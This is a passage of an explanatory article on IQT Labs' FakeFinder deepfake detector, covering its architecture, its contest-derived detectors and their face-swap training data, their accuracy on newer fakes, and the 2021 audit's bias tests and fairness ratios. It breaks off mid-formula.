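# FakeFinder, the deepfake detection framework from IQT Labs

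## What FakeFinder is and how it scores a video

FakeFinder is an open-source prototype that IQT Labs released in 2021 for detecting deepfakes in video. A user uploads a video, the software runs it through six detection models that outside teams had built for public contests, and a web page shows the six results together. Later that year, colleagues of the developers audited the tool, and IQT Labs published the findings.

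IQT Labs belongs to In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that the CIA founded in 1999 to bring commercial technology to US intelligence agencies. In-Q-Tel mostly buys stakes in young companies. According to Washington Technology's *In-Q-Tel's newest investments eye data storage and deepfake defense* (2025), one of its two newest investments that March was in deepfake defence. IQT Labs' engineers and data scientists instead build software prototypes for national security problems and publish the code, data and papers.

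A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording that someone has made or altered with a deep learning model to show something that did not happen. A deep learning model is a large neural network trained on examples. The most common kind of deepfake is the face swap, which puts one person's face on another person's moving body.

A detector is a trained model that takes a video and returns a confidence score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means the model is more confident that the video is fake. Five of FakeFinder's six detectors come from Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge. Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias explain in *DeepFake Detection Challenge, Pt. II* how the winning entry scores a whole video. One network finds the faces, a second estimates whether they look manipulated, and the program averages the second network's predictions over 32 frames.

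Somebody has to pick a threshold, say 0.5, above which a video counts as fake. The detector can then produce false positives, which are real videos flagged as fake, and false negatives, which are fake videos passed as real. A higher threshold gives fewer false positives but more false negatives. In *AI Assurance*, a series of posts about the audit, Brennen and Ashley pictured the user as an intelligence analyst sifting through found videos. They advised any organisation that adopts the tool to set its thresholds in advance, so that people know how confident a prediction must be before they may act on it.

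For an analyst like that, the rarity of fakes matters as much as the threshold. In a made-up example, the analyst has found 10,000 videos, 100 of them fake, and the detector flags 90% of the fakes and 5% of the real videos. It flags 90 fakes and 495 real videos, so fewer than one in six of the flagged videos is fake.

The developers were working on the more basic problem of getting a detector to run at all. A contest entry only has to do well on the organisers' fixed dataset. IQT Labs pointed out in its announcement of FakeFinder that the people who need to check a video often lack the skills of the data scientists who built the model. The winning models were public, but that was little help to an analyst who could not install them. FakeFinder was meant to let such analysts use the models, and its developers left the models as they were.

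FakeFinder probably came out in the first half of 2021 or very soon after. Its announcement is undated but lists an audit as a future plan, and that audit began in July 2021. The auditors also said their colleagues had developed the tool earlier that year. The code is on GitHub under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, including commercially, provided they keep the copyright and licence notices.

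### A video's path through the system

FakeFinder runs on cloud servers that its operator rents from Amazon. Brennen and Ashley counted eight, which fits IQT Labs' description of one server for the web page, one for handling requests, and one for each detector.

Each server runs its program in a Docker container, a sealed package that holds the program and every software library it needs. Different teams wrote the six detectors, and research code often depends on specific library versions that conflict with those another program needs. Separate containers keep the detectors from interfering with one another.

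A single video goes through these steps:

1. The user opens the web page and uploads the video, which FakeFinder places in cloud storage. The page can also play the video back, with a set of adjustment sliders.
2. The user chooses which detectors to run and submits the request. It goes to the request server, which IQT Labs calls the API server (an API, or application programming interface, is the part of a system that other programs can send requests to).
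3. The request server sends each chosen detector's server a list of the files to check.
4. Each detector's server copies the video from storage and runs its model. All of them work at the same time, so the user waits for the slowest detector and not for the sum of all six.
5. Each detector's server sends back one score. The web page shows the scores in a graph and a table, coloured on a scale from blue to red, along with a "collective score" for the group.

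The user can then remove detectors from the graph and download the result. Programs can send requests directly to the API server, which is how an organisation would build FakeFinder into its existing software.

Each detector returns a single number, which doesn't show which face or which second of the video raised the score. An analyst who wants to know why a video scored 0.93 has to watch it.

### Two modes, and what 100,000 videos cost

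IQT Labs built FakeFinder to run in two modes, one for small jobs and one for large ones. In the "hot/warm" mode, each detector has one preconfigured server, which is either running (hot) or switched off but quick to start (warm). Results come back fast, but a large batch of videos has to queue because each detector has only one server.

FakeFinder's "cold" mode is for large batches of videos. It creates several new servers for each detector and splits the batch between them. Starting the servers adds a delay, so the mode makes sense only when the batch is large enough that splitting it saves more time than the delay adds. The mode has no web page, so users submit the batch through the API.

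Cold mode depends partly on storing a detector's code and weights separately. The weights are the numbers set by training, often many millions of them. IQT Labs keeps the code in the container and the weights on a shared network drive, which the container attaches when it starts. Many servers can read the drive at once. Methods of making deepfakes change quickly, so a detector soon becomes outdated unless someone retrains it on newer fakes. Separate storage makes these updates easier, because the new weights can go on the drive without anyone rebuilding the container.

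The same layout can take more detectors, and the repository includes templates and instructions for adding one. Judging by the design of the first six, the developer would package the code in a container, wrap it in a small web service that takes requests from the API server, and put the weights on the shared drive.

IQT Labs also published an estimate of what a batch of 100,000 videos would take with different numbers of machines. More machines cut the running time sharply and added only about $1 to the total cost. These were extrapolations, not a bill for a job of that size, but the result is less surprising than it looks, because cloud companies charge by machine-time. Suppose the batch needs W hours of computing in total, each of m machines takes s hours to start, and a machine costs p dollars an hour. Then:

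- running time = s + W/m
- cost = p(W + ms)

The main term in the cost, pW, doesn't depend on the number of machines, m; only the total start-up time grows with m. With illustrative values of 1,000 hours for W and 0.1 hours for s, going from 10 machines to 100 cuts the running time from about 100 hours to about 10 and adds 9 machine-hours to a total of roughly 1,000.

The estimate covers only computing. At the invented error rates used earlier, a batch of 100,000 videos containing 1,000 fakes would give analysts 4,950 false alarms to review, and adding machines would not reduce that number. For most organisations, the analysts' time would cost far more than the servers.

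### What a combined score can add

IQT Labs gives no formula for the collective score in its announcement, but a plain average is the simplest way to combine scores and a good case for working out how much six detectors can improve on one.

Averaging helps because separate mistakes partly cancel. Let a detector's error be its score minus the right answer, where the right answer is 1 for a fake video and 0 for a real one. Suppose that n detectors all have the same error variance, σ², and that the errors of any two of them have correlation r. The variance of the average's error is then

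(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] = σ² × [r + (1 − r)/n].

The bracket on the right is the fraction of one detector's variance that remains after averaging. With six detectors whose errors are unrelated (r = 0), 17% remains. At r = 0.5 it is 58%, and at r = 0.8 it is 83%. These values of r are illustrations, not measurements of FakeFinder. At r = 0.8, averaging six detectors reduces variance only as much as averaging about 1.2 independent ones. Adding more would hardly help, since the fraction can never fall below r.

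r is probably well above zero, because the five detectors from Facebook's contest learned from the same dataset. Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias also reported that all five used video frames and ignored the sound, and that at least three used versions of the same image-recognition network, EfficientNet. Three of the five were already ensembles, meaning groups of networks with a combined output, so they had some of the benefit of averaging before FakeFinder used them. The sixth detector, from a different contest, may be more independent, but it is only one of six.

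The developers did examine how far their detectors agree. *Do Deepfakes Discriminate?*, a set of slides about the audit by Hall and Burt, reproduces a chart from the FakeFinder repository of the correlations between the six models' predictions. But correlated predictions don't necessarily mean correlated errors. Two excellent detectors will both give high scores to fakes and low scores to real videos, so their predictions will correlate strongly even if their rare mistakes are unrelated. To estimate r, one has to subtract the right answer from each score first.

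The formula also leaves out errors that all the detectors share on a given kind of video, because variance measures only how much their scores differ. If all six detectors were trained on face swaps and give low scores to some other manipulation, their average will also be low, and an analyst could easily mistake their agreement for six independent findings that the video is real.

The separate scores are useful because an average hides disagreement. If five detectors return 0.10 and the sixth returns 0.95, the average is 0.24, which suggests the video is real. The separate scores show that one detector found something the others did not, and an analyst may want to know which detector it was and what it is good at. FakeFinder's page shows these scores, but an analyst needs to know how the detectors differ to make use of them.

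A Greek research institute and partners including the news agency Agence France-Presse took a different approach with their MeVer service, which returns one probability for the whole video. *The MeVer DeepFake Detection Service* (Baxevanakis, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues, 2022) describes how the service splits the video into shots, samples up to 64 frames from each, and groups the faces it finds so that each group should hold one person. Five models score every face, and the service averages their results. It then averages the scores within each group, uses the highest group score for the shot, and uses the highest shot score for the video.

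Taking the highest score suits the problem because a long video with one altered face in one shot is still a fake, and averaging over the whole video would hide it. But every extra face adds another chance of a false alarm. If each genuine face had a 5% chance of scoring too high, independently of the others, a real video with ten faces would be wrongly flagged about 40% of the time. MeVer makes this less of a problem by also showing the score for each shot, so a user can see where the alarm came from. Its five models probably have correlated errors too, because four of them were trained on the same Facebook dataset as FakeFinder's detectors.

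DeepFake-O-Meter, from the University at Buffalo, is closer to FakeFinder because it is a public website that runs many detectors and reports their results separately. In University at Buffalo's *UB’s DeepFake-o-Meter democratizes deepfake detection* (2024), Siwei Lyu, who leads the team behind it, described the same bottleneck that IQT Labs had in mind, which is that journalists and police often had to go through a specialist to have a file checked. The site had 12 detectors when Baxevanakis and colleagues described it in 2022. University at Buffalo's *DeepFake-o-meter* page lists five new methods for images, video and audio in November 2025, and the use of the site by Agence France-Presse's fact-checkers in January 2026. The page also has a warning that the detectors are research prototypes and may give inaccurate or inconsistent results. A visitor needs only a browser, whereas a FakeFinder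 user needs an Amazon cloud account and someone who can set up eight servers. But an intelligence agency could hardly upload sensitive footage to a public website, and with FakeFinder it can keep the videos on servers it controls.

### The audit

Andrea Brennen, a vice president for design and data visualisation at IQT Labs, and Ryan Ashley, a senior software engineer there, led the audit from July to September 2021. It was the organisation's first audit of an AI tool. *Finding Deepfakes* (Brennan, Sutherlin and colleagues, 2025), an article about a classroom exercise based on the tool, dates the full report to October 2021 and the first blog summary to 4 January 2022.

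The audit was an in-house review by colleagues of the people who had built the tool. Hall and Burt define an audit more strictly, as an official exercise in which independent parties track adherence to a policy or law, though they accept that the word also covers internal reviews. The auditors had outside help from Hall and Burt's own firm, BNH.AI, a Washington law firm run jointly by lawyers and data scientists. It advised on the tests for bias, and Brennen and Ashley credit it with carrying them out. The auditors also took advice from specialists in disinformation, AI policy and media ethics.

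The auditors used the *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* as their guide, which the U.S. Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in June 2020. It consists mostly of questions for people who buy, build or use AI in intelligence work, in ten sections that run from a system's purpose to its stewardship. The questions include how false positives and false negatives could affect the mission and the people under analysis, and whether anyone has tested the system for security threats at every level. The framework is explicitly "not a checklist" and sets no pass mark.

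Brennen and Ashley could not answer everything in three months, so they chose four of the ten sections: purpose, human judgment and accountability, undesired bias, and testing. They then examined FakeFinder from four perspectives. They looked at the servers and software for cybersecurity, the detectors and their training data for bias, the way the web page presents its results for user experience, and the part the tool might play in an analyst's work for ethics.

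Only one of those four perspectives is about attackers, and the auditors had evidence for dividing their effort that way. Earlier in 2021, IQT Labs and BNH.AI had collected 169 failures of AI tools reported in the news since 1988. Of these, 95% involved no attack. People had skipped tests, trained models on skewed data without noticing, or misread what a tool's output meant. News reports are a poor sample, since companies have reason to hide attacks that the public hasn't noticed, but the imbalance is large. It also explains why Brennen and Ashley kept asking themselves and their advisers, from all four perspectives, "Is what we're getting out of this tool what we think we're getting?"

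## What its detectors count as a deepfake

The auditors' first finding was that FakeFinder is really a face-swap detector, which is narrower than users might think. Users could not learn this from its documentation or web page. A detector learns what counts as fake from the videos labelled as fake in its training data, so the finding can be checked against that data. For five of the six detectors, the training data came from Facebook.

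### Facebook's dataset

Facebook announced the Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) in September 2019 with Microsoft, the Partnership on AI and several universities. It opened the contest that December with $1 million in prizes. To make training data for contestants, it hired 3,426 actors and filmed them talking in ordinary indoor and outdoor settings, without professional lighting or make-up. All of them agreed to let Facebook manipulate their faces. Facebook ran short of time and computing power and used only 960 of the actors, according to *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020). The dataset still has 128,154 clips, 104,500 of them fake.

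Facebook made its fakes by swapping faces, mostly with a deepfake autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses a picture into a short code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from the code. For a face swap, two people share one encoder but each has a separate decoder. The encoder learns what their faces have in common, such as pose and lighting, and each decoder learns one person's features. The program then encodes a frame of the first person and rebuilds it with the second person's decoder, which puts the second person's face in the first person's pose. Facebook trained 6,683 pairs of people, each of which took about a day on one graphics processor. It matched people who looked alike because their swaps came out better.

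Three other methods use generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. A fifth method, the morphable mask, finds landmarks in both faces and warps the pixels of one to fit the other, without using machine learning.

Contestants received a training set of 119,154 ten-second clips, 84% of them fake. A public test set of 4,000 clips determined the leaderboard during the contest, and a hidden test set of 10,000 clips determined the winners. Half the clips in each test set were fake. Half of the hidden set showed actors who appeared in neither of the other sets, and the other half came from the internet. Facebook also altered about 79% of its own test clips, for example by adding blur, noise or text or by changing the frame rate, to imitate what happens to videos online.

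### Log loss and the contest results

The contest ranked entries by log loss. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *DeeperForensics Challenge 2020 on Real-World Face Forgery Detection*, who used the same measure for the contest that produced FakeFinder's sixth detector, write it out as

log loss = −(1/N) × Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

where N is the number of videos, yᵢ is 1 if video i is fake and 0 if it is real, and pᵢ is the detector's score. One of the two terms is always zero, so each video simply adds minus the logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the right answer. A fake video that scores 0.9 adds 0.11, one that scores 0.5 adds 0.69, and one that scores 0.01 adds 4.61. That last mistake costs as much as about 44 fakes scored at 0.9, so contestants had good reason to avoid extreme scores.

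IQT Labs entered the contest too. Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias took 30 frames from the first three seconds of each video and looked for faults in the sequence of faces. They added a network that analysed the raw sound and another that analysed each frame's frequency spectrum, meaning how its detail divides between coarse and fine patterns. Each addition lowered the loss, which reached 0.44 on the public test set but rose to 0.56 on the hidden set. Most other entries also got worse, and IQT Labs dropped only one place.

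Always answering 0.5 would give a log loss of 0.69. The five winners did better than that on the hidden set, but their results depended heavily on where the videos came from.

| Detector | Rank on public set | Log loss, whole hidden set | Log loss, Facebook's own clips | Log loss, internet videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selimsef | 4 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| WM | 37 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| NTechLab | 6 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
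| Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| The Medics | 17 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.66 |

The internet videos are the closest thing in the contest to what an analyst would upload, and on those the winners barely improved on scoring every video 0.5. NTechLab did slightly worse. The detectors still ranked the videos better than chance would. Dolhansky and colleagues report that the best models reached an AUC of 0.734 on the internet videos. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real video, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the detectors gave too many confident scores that were wrong. When Selimsef was set to catch 90% of the internet fakes, only 54% of the videos it flagged were fake.

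Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) gives Selimsef's accuracy on the hidden set as 65.18%, compared with 82.56% for the best model on the public set. The organisers seem to have calculated the 65.18% by converting Selimsef's log loss of 0.42798 into an average probability, since e^(−0.42798) is 0.6518. The share of videos that Selimsef classified correctly was probably higher, because a few confident mistakes lower this kind of average sharply.

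IQT Labs' two posts about the contest disagree on how many entries beat guessing. Hampel-Arias and Lomnitz's *DeepFake Detection Challenge* gives about 40%, and the second post gives about 60%. According to Dolhansky and colleagues, 60% of entries had a log loss of 0.69, the score for guessing, or lower. The second post is about right, if a little generous, because many entries only matched guessing. The 40% appears to be the share that did worse than guessing.

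### The six detectors

The other five detectors broadly follow the same steps as the winning entry, Selimsef. Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias attributed the success of the five DFDC winners more to how they altered the training images than to their choice of network. Such alterations keep a network from memorising its examples.

- Selimsef, by Selim Seferbekov, uses the image-recognition network EfficientNet. Seferbekov removed parts of faces during training, so that the network could not rely on any single feature.
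- WM uses a different image network, Xception. During training, a second network found the parts of a face that most affected the result, and the program then either zoomed in on them or removed them.
- NTechLab combines several EfficientNets, one of which can analyse a sequence of frames. Its developers blended fake frames with the real frames behind them, in varying proportions, and trained on the mixtures.
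- Eighteen Years Old combines six networks, some for single frames and some for video, using a formula that its developers designed for this contest.
- The Medics combines seven networks, three of which analyse movement over time. It needs at least 30 consecutive frames.
- Boken averages three small EfficientNets over 15 frames and keeps its scores between 0.01 and 0.99, which limits the cost of a confident mistake.

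Meta AI says that all five DFDC winners used EfficientNet, but Dolhansky and colleagues mention it for only three of them. If Meta AI is right, the winners' mistakes may overlap even more.

Boken won the DeeperForensics Challenge in 2020 with a log loss of 0.27, compared with 0.37 for the runner-up. Those scores come from a different test set, so they don't show that Boken is better than the DFDC winners. Jiang and colleagues built the DeeperForensics dataset from face swaps too, using footage of 100 paid actors. Boken's developers added five other public datasets, including an early preview of Facebook's, so even Boken is not fully independent of the other five detectors.

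Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias wrote that FakeFinder would combine the five DFDC winners with IQT Labs' own entry. Boken later took the place of that entry, and IQT Labs gave no reason for the change when it announced the tool. IQT Labs' entry had used sound, but none of FakeFinder's detectors do.

### The limit was public, but users did not see it

*SoK* (Le, Kim and colleagues, 2024) divides deepfakes of faces into face swaps, reenactments and synthesis. A reenactment keeps the person's own face but gives it someone else's expressions and movements, so that a politician seems to deliver a speech they never gave. Synthesis creates a new image. Only five of the 51 leading detectors from 2019 to 2023 that the paper reviewed were for synthesis, so FakeFinder's narrow range was not unusual, but its users had no warning of it.

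Brennen and Ashley wrote that they "believe" all the fakes in Facebook's training data were face swaps. They could have been more definite, because Dolhansky and colleagues had described the data in June 2020, about a year before FakeFinder came out. They defined a deepfake as a video that contains a swapped face and is produced by a deep neural network, and they listed the methods used to make the training clips. According to Meta AI, the winners fine-tuned their networks only on this data.

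IQT Labs knew about the limit too. Hampel-Arias and Lomnitz explained in their post that the videos labelled as deepfakes were the ones with swapped faces, and the announcement of FakeFinder described its goal as finding videos altered to show a different person's face. But the announcement also called each score the model's confidence that the video is a deepfake, and the web page just showed scores for real versus fake. An analyst would have had to read a research paper or the company's blog to find out what "fake" meant.

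The contestants had less chance to know, because Facebook kept its methods secret until the contest was over.

Face swapping and reenactment are easy to confuse. Brennen and Ashley illustrated face swapping with a well-known fake video of Barack Obama by the comedian Jordan Peele. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) describes that video as Peele's voice and lip movements mapped onto footage of Obama. On that description it is a reenactment, since the face is still Obama's, and FakeFinder's detectors may not have been trained to recognise videos like the auditors' example.

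### Four hard cases

Facebook's labels do not always match its definition of a deepfake. The definition contrasts deepfakes with cheapfakes, which are misleading videos made with ordinary software, without machine learning.

| Video | Under Facebook's definition | In Facebook's data |
|---|---|---|
| Real footage with a swapped voice | Not a deepfake, as no face is swapped | Real |
| Face swap made without machine learning | Cheapfake | Fake |
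| Slowed footage of a real event | Cheapfake | Not a type of fake |
| Wholly generated scene | Unclear | Absent from the training set |

Facebook used a neural network to change the speaker's voice in some clips, chosen regardless of whether their faces were real. It did not count a changed voice as a deepfake. Since none of FakeFinder's detectors uses sound, the tool could easily give a low score to genuine footage of a minister with an invented speech dubbed over it.

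A face swap made without machine learning is by definition a cheapfake, but Facebook included such swaps, made with a morphable mask, in the training set and labelled them as fake. In practice, the label depended on whether a face had been swapped, regardless of technique. FakeFinder's detectors are therefore somewhat prepared for crude swaps.

The auditors seem to have misread how the contest treated slowed footage. They thought that the test data included cheapfakes, such as videos with altered frame rates, and that Facebook wanted to see whether the detectors would catch them. But Dolhansky and colleagues list frame-rate changes among the random alterations they made to their test clips. They altered 79% of the clips and only half were fake, so many real clips must have been altered too. A detector had to ignore such changes to do well, so the contest favoured detectors that classify slowed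 footage as real. The auditors had better reason to be uncertain about the internet videos, because the paper does not explain in detail how Facebook chose or labelled them.

A wholly generated scene falls outside the main definition because it contains no swapped face, although the same footnote also uses "deepfake" more loosely for any fake video made with machine learning. The training set had no examples of wholly generated scenes. These scenes also lack the seam where a new face meets an old head, which is one of the flaws a face-swap detector can use. The detectors might detect other flaws in them, but this would need to be tested.

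IQT Labs has published two different claims about fakes other than face swaps. In the audit, Brennen and Ashley concluded that they could not characterise which of these FakeFinder would catch. In a 2023 post, *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI*, Brennen wrote that models trained on Facebook's data "failed to find other kinds of deepfakes", but gave no test results to support this. The published contest results can't settle the matter because they do not separate the internet videos by type of manipulation. The evidence supports the audit's more cautious claim. Boken is a further reason for caution, since one of its extra training datasets, FaceForensics++, contains reenactments as well as face swaps. Brennen's claim is still a plausible prediction, so an analyst should read a low score as meaning, at most, that the detectors found no face swap.

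### How detectors do on newer fakes

Researchers have since tested other detectors on much newer material. None of FakeFinder's six models is named in the three tests with detailed results below, so the results are only indirect evidence of how FakeFinder might perform on such material.

Detectors already struggle with newer face swaps. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) tested six open-source detectors on more than 500,000 fake images made for the study with two popular face-swapping programs, SimSwap and Inswapper. On the Inswapper images, four of the six had an AUC of 0.60 or less. The best detector on SimSwap images reached 0.96, but its AUC fell to 0.39 on fakes shrunk to 128 pixels. An AUC below 0.5 means that a detector tends to rate fakes as more genuine than real images. The test used still images, so it didn't measure how well detectors spot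 faults in movement. The results still suggest that even "face-swap detector" is too broad a description for a tool trained on face swaps from 2019.

Chandra and colleagues tested detectors on 45 hours of video that people came across in 2024 and flagged as possibly manipulated, either on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. Three open-source video detectors had AUCs of 0.63, 0.51 and 0.50, down from between 0.87 and 0.96 on the datasets in their original papers. The best commercial video detector was right 78% of the time. People tend to submit videos they can't judge for themselves, so these were probably harder to classify than the videos people see on an average day, but the videos an analyst checks would be too.

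The same study offers some evidence on fakes other than face swaps. Two of the open-source detectors were on average 21 percentage points less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, the technology behind generators such as OpenAI's Sora. Retraining on part of the new collection cut that gap to about 5 points, but the gap for changes to objects, places or bodies grew from 17 points to 35. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), a test on political deepfakes from social media, similarly found that paid detectors did better than free ones but that all of them struggled, especially with video.

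The hardest of these tests for FakeFinder's kind of detector uses wholly generated scenes. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent video generators to imitate 271 real five-second clips of one person speaking, which produced 2,420 fakes. They tested nine recent detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++. The best had an AUC of 0.70, and most were close to 0.5. One that had scored 0.94 on a collection of face swaps and talking faces scored 0.50 on this test.

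Volunteers, who saw the clips without sound, also had trouble, recognising only 52.6% of the fakes. Shykula and colleagues call this near chance, which slightly understates the volunteers' performance. They wrongly flagged only 24% of the real clips, whereas someone guessing would flag real and fake clips equally often.

Shykula and colleagues also retrained the best detector on clips from one generator at a time and tested it on other types of scene. Training on HunyuanVideo clips raised its average AUC across all the generators from 0.76 to 0.82, and its AUC on Google's Veo 3.1, which was not in the training data, from 0.77 to 0.96. Training on clips from a second generator hardly changed the average, and training on clips from a third lowered it to 0.72. Anyone retraining FakeFinder's detectors would therefore have to test which new fakes are worth training on.

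## Whether its errors fall equally across groups of people

A detector that does well on average can still make far more mistakes on some groups of people than on others. IQT Labs' auditors had reason to suspect that FakeFinder had this problem, because Facebook researchers had already found it in the five contest-winning detectors that the tool uses.

### Facebook's check on the contest winners

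In April 2021, Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI*, introduced a dataset called Casual Conversations. It has 45,186 videos of 3,011 paid actors, who gave their own age and gender. Eight raters judged the actors' apparent skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest). Facebook had used some of this footage in the DFDC's hidden test set, so the researchers could match 4,945 test videos to these labels. They then calculated each winner's log loss by group:

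| Detector | All videos | Type I | Type IV | Type V | Type VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selimsef | 0.195 | 0.147 | 0.148 | 0.208 | 0.265 |
| WM | 0.176 | 0.110 | 0.146 | 0.183 | 0.202 |
| NTechLab | 0.166 | 0.142 | 0.099 | 0.176 | 0.209 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.144 | 0.177 | 0.209 |
| The Medics | 0.213 | 0.164 | 0.189 | 0.202 | 0.219 |

All five detectors did worse on skin type VI than on type I. But Eighteen Years Old and The Medics did slightly better on type V than overall, and The Medics did worst on type III. These two detectors' results don't fully fit the statement by Hazirbas and colleagues that every detector's loss rises dramatically on darker skin.

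Age and gender mattered less than skin tone, and the direction of their effects varied between detectors. For example, Selimsef did worse on men, while WM did worse on women. Four of the five detectors did slightly better on dimly lit videos, so poor lighting doesn't obviously explain the skin-tone gap.

Log loss combines both kinds of error, so the researchers also counted the real videos that each detector classified as fake. They call these "false negatives", but the usual term in deepfake detection is "false positives". Each detector produced between 141 and 307 of them. Between 42% and 50% of these showed someone with skin type V or VI, though only about a third of the people in Casual Conversations have those skin types. If the real videos in the test set had the same mix, the false positive rate for darker-skinned people was about 1.4 to 2 times the rate for everyone else.

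All five winning detectors wrongly flagged the same 38 real videos as fake. If roughly half of the 4,945 videos were real and the detectors made their mistakes independently, the expected number of real videos flagged by all five would be well below one. This is direct evidence that their errors are correlated, which limits what FakeFinder gains by combining them. Half of the 38 videos showed people with the two darkest skin types, so an analyst who trusts a unanimous result could easily mistake real videos of these people for fakes.

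### How the auditors tested for bias

The audit's own test was much smaller. BNH.AI, the law firm that advised the auditors, tested two of the six detectors, Selimsef and NTechLab, on part of an early sample of Facebook's data. *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues, 2019) describes that sample as 5,214 clips of 66 people.

The sample had no labels for race or gender, so the audit team labelled a small subset by hand, classing people as East Asian, Black, South Asian or White, and as female or male. Brennen and Ashley acknowledged that these labels record how people looked to the team and may not match how those people would describe themselves. They also wished that a more diverse group had done the labelling. The categories come from US law, which is a real limitation for a tool meant for intelligence work. An article from NDU Press (2025),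 the publisher of the US National Defense University, warns that such categories can hide important differences within foreign populations.

Each face swap combines two people, so the auditors also had to decide whose race and gender to count. They found no precedent for testing this kind of detector. They tested Selimsef four times, by face and by body, on both training clips and test clips. The results for faces and bodies were similar, so they tested NTechLab by face only. The results were probably similar because Facebook paired people who looked alike, including in skin tone. They might differ for fakes that combine less similar people.

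### The three measures

The ethics framework behind the audit covers undesired bias, but Brennen later pointed out that it doesn't specify how to test for bias or how much bias should count as a significant risk. BNH.AI took its tests from discrimination law and statistics.

The adverse impact ratio compares how often a detector flags two groups:

adverse impact ratio = (share of the group's videos flagged as fake) / (share of the comparison group's videos flagged as fake)

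BNH.AI used White people as the comparison group for race and men for gender. It took its threshold from the four-fifths rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024). Under this rule, federal agencies generally treat an employer's selection rate for a group as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. An employer that hires 50% of White applicants and 35% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.7 and fails. BNH.AI accepted ratios from 0.8 to 1.25 and considered 0.9 to 1.11 ideal.

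The rule's legal position has weakened since the audit. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the hiring guidelines containing it rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, a proposal to rescind the EEOC's decades-old guidelines has gone to the White House for review. But the rule was written for hiring, so its 0.8 threshold was always just a convenient convention for a deepfake detector.

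Differential validity is a difference between groups in how accurate a model is or how often it errs. BNH.AI measured it by dividing one group's rate by the comparison group's, using the same acceptable range. The two error rates are:

- false positive rate = real videos flagged as fake / all real videos
- false negative rate = fake videos passed as real / all fake videos

The true negative rate is 1 minus the false positive rate, and the true positive rate is 1 minus the false negative rate.

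Finally, BNH.AI used t-tests to compare the average scores that the detectors gave to fake videos of each group. A common form of the test is

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where x̄ is a group's average score, s is the standard deviation of its scores and n is its number of videos. The further t is from zero, the harder it is to put the difference down to chance. BNH.AI used the customary 5% cut-off, meaning that a difference counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

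### What the published ratios imply

Hall and Burt published these ratios for one of the detectors. They didn't name it, but Brennen and Ashley attribute the same false positive result on the training clips to NTechLab.

| Groups compared | Adverse impact | Accuracy | True positive | False positive | True negative | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian / White | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.012 | 6.438 | 0.973 | 0.394 |
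| Black / White | 0.821 | 0.969 | 0.951 | 0.000 | 1.005 | 3.488 |
| South Asian / White | 0.694 | 1.017 | 1.020 | 0.000 | 1.005 | 0.000 |
| Female / male | 1.035 | 0.988 | 0.987 | undefined | 0.992 | 2.276 |

The audit's most striking number is the 6.438. Real videos with East Asian faces had 644% of the false positive rate of those with White faces. A ratio like this doesn't reveal how common the errors were, but the true negative ratio makes it possible to work that out. (The rates and counts below are all calculations from rounded ratios, so they are approximate.) If w is the false positive rate for White faces, then

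(1 − 6.438w) / (1 − w) = 0.973

which gives w ≈ 0.5%, and about 3.2% for East Asian faces. If those rates held up in use, they would mean about 320 false alarms in every 10,000 real videos of East Asian people, compared with 50 for White people.

The differences in false positive rates probably would not hold up, because the counts behind them were probably tiny. The simplest counts that fit are one false positive among 32 real videos with East Asian faces and one among 206 with White faces, which give a ratio of 6.4375 and also reproduce the true negative ratios. Larger counts could fit too, but the team labelled only a small subset. If these are the right counts, the 644% figure depends on two videos. Even with equal error rates, at least one of two false positives would fall among the 32 East Asian videos about a quarter of the time. Male faces had no false positives, so the ratio for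 women is undefined, which also suggests that there were few real videos to test on.

Hall and Burt's slides say that 28% of the videos in the preview dataset were fake. Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues give the ratio of fake to original videos as 1 to 0.28, which means that 78% were fake (1/1.28). Hall and Burt seem to have mistaken the ratio for a percentage. Only about 22% of the clips were real, so the false positive rates were calculated from much less data than the false negative rates.

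That makes the result for Black faces more worrying than the 644%, although it got less attention. NTechLab missed about 6.8% of fakes with Black faces, compared with 2.0% of those with White faces. Hall and Burt had introduced their test by asking what would happen if an intelligence agency's detector worked better for Joe Biden than for Barack Obama, and NTechLab's results show that kind of gap. The same detector had no false positives on Black faces, whereas Hazirbas and colleagues found that darker-skinned people accounted for a disproportionate share of its false positives. The audit's sample had so few real videos that the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

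### Why the South Asian ratio need not mean worse detection

Only one adverse impact ratio failed the four-fifths rule, the 0.694 for South Asian faces. Hall and Burt interpreted it to mean that for every 1,000 deepfakes detected with White faces, one would expect 694 with South Asian faces. The false negative ratio for South Asian faces is zero, so the low adverse impact ratio does not mean that the detector missed deepfakes with those faces. It had no false positives on them either.

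The adverse impact ratio also depends on how many of each group's videos are actually fake. If π is that share, then

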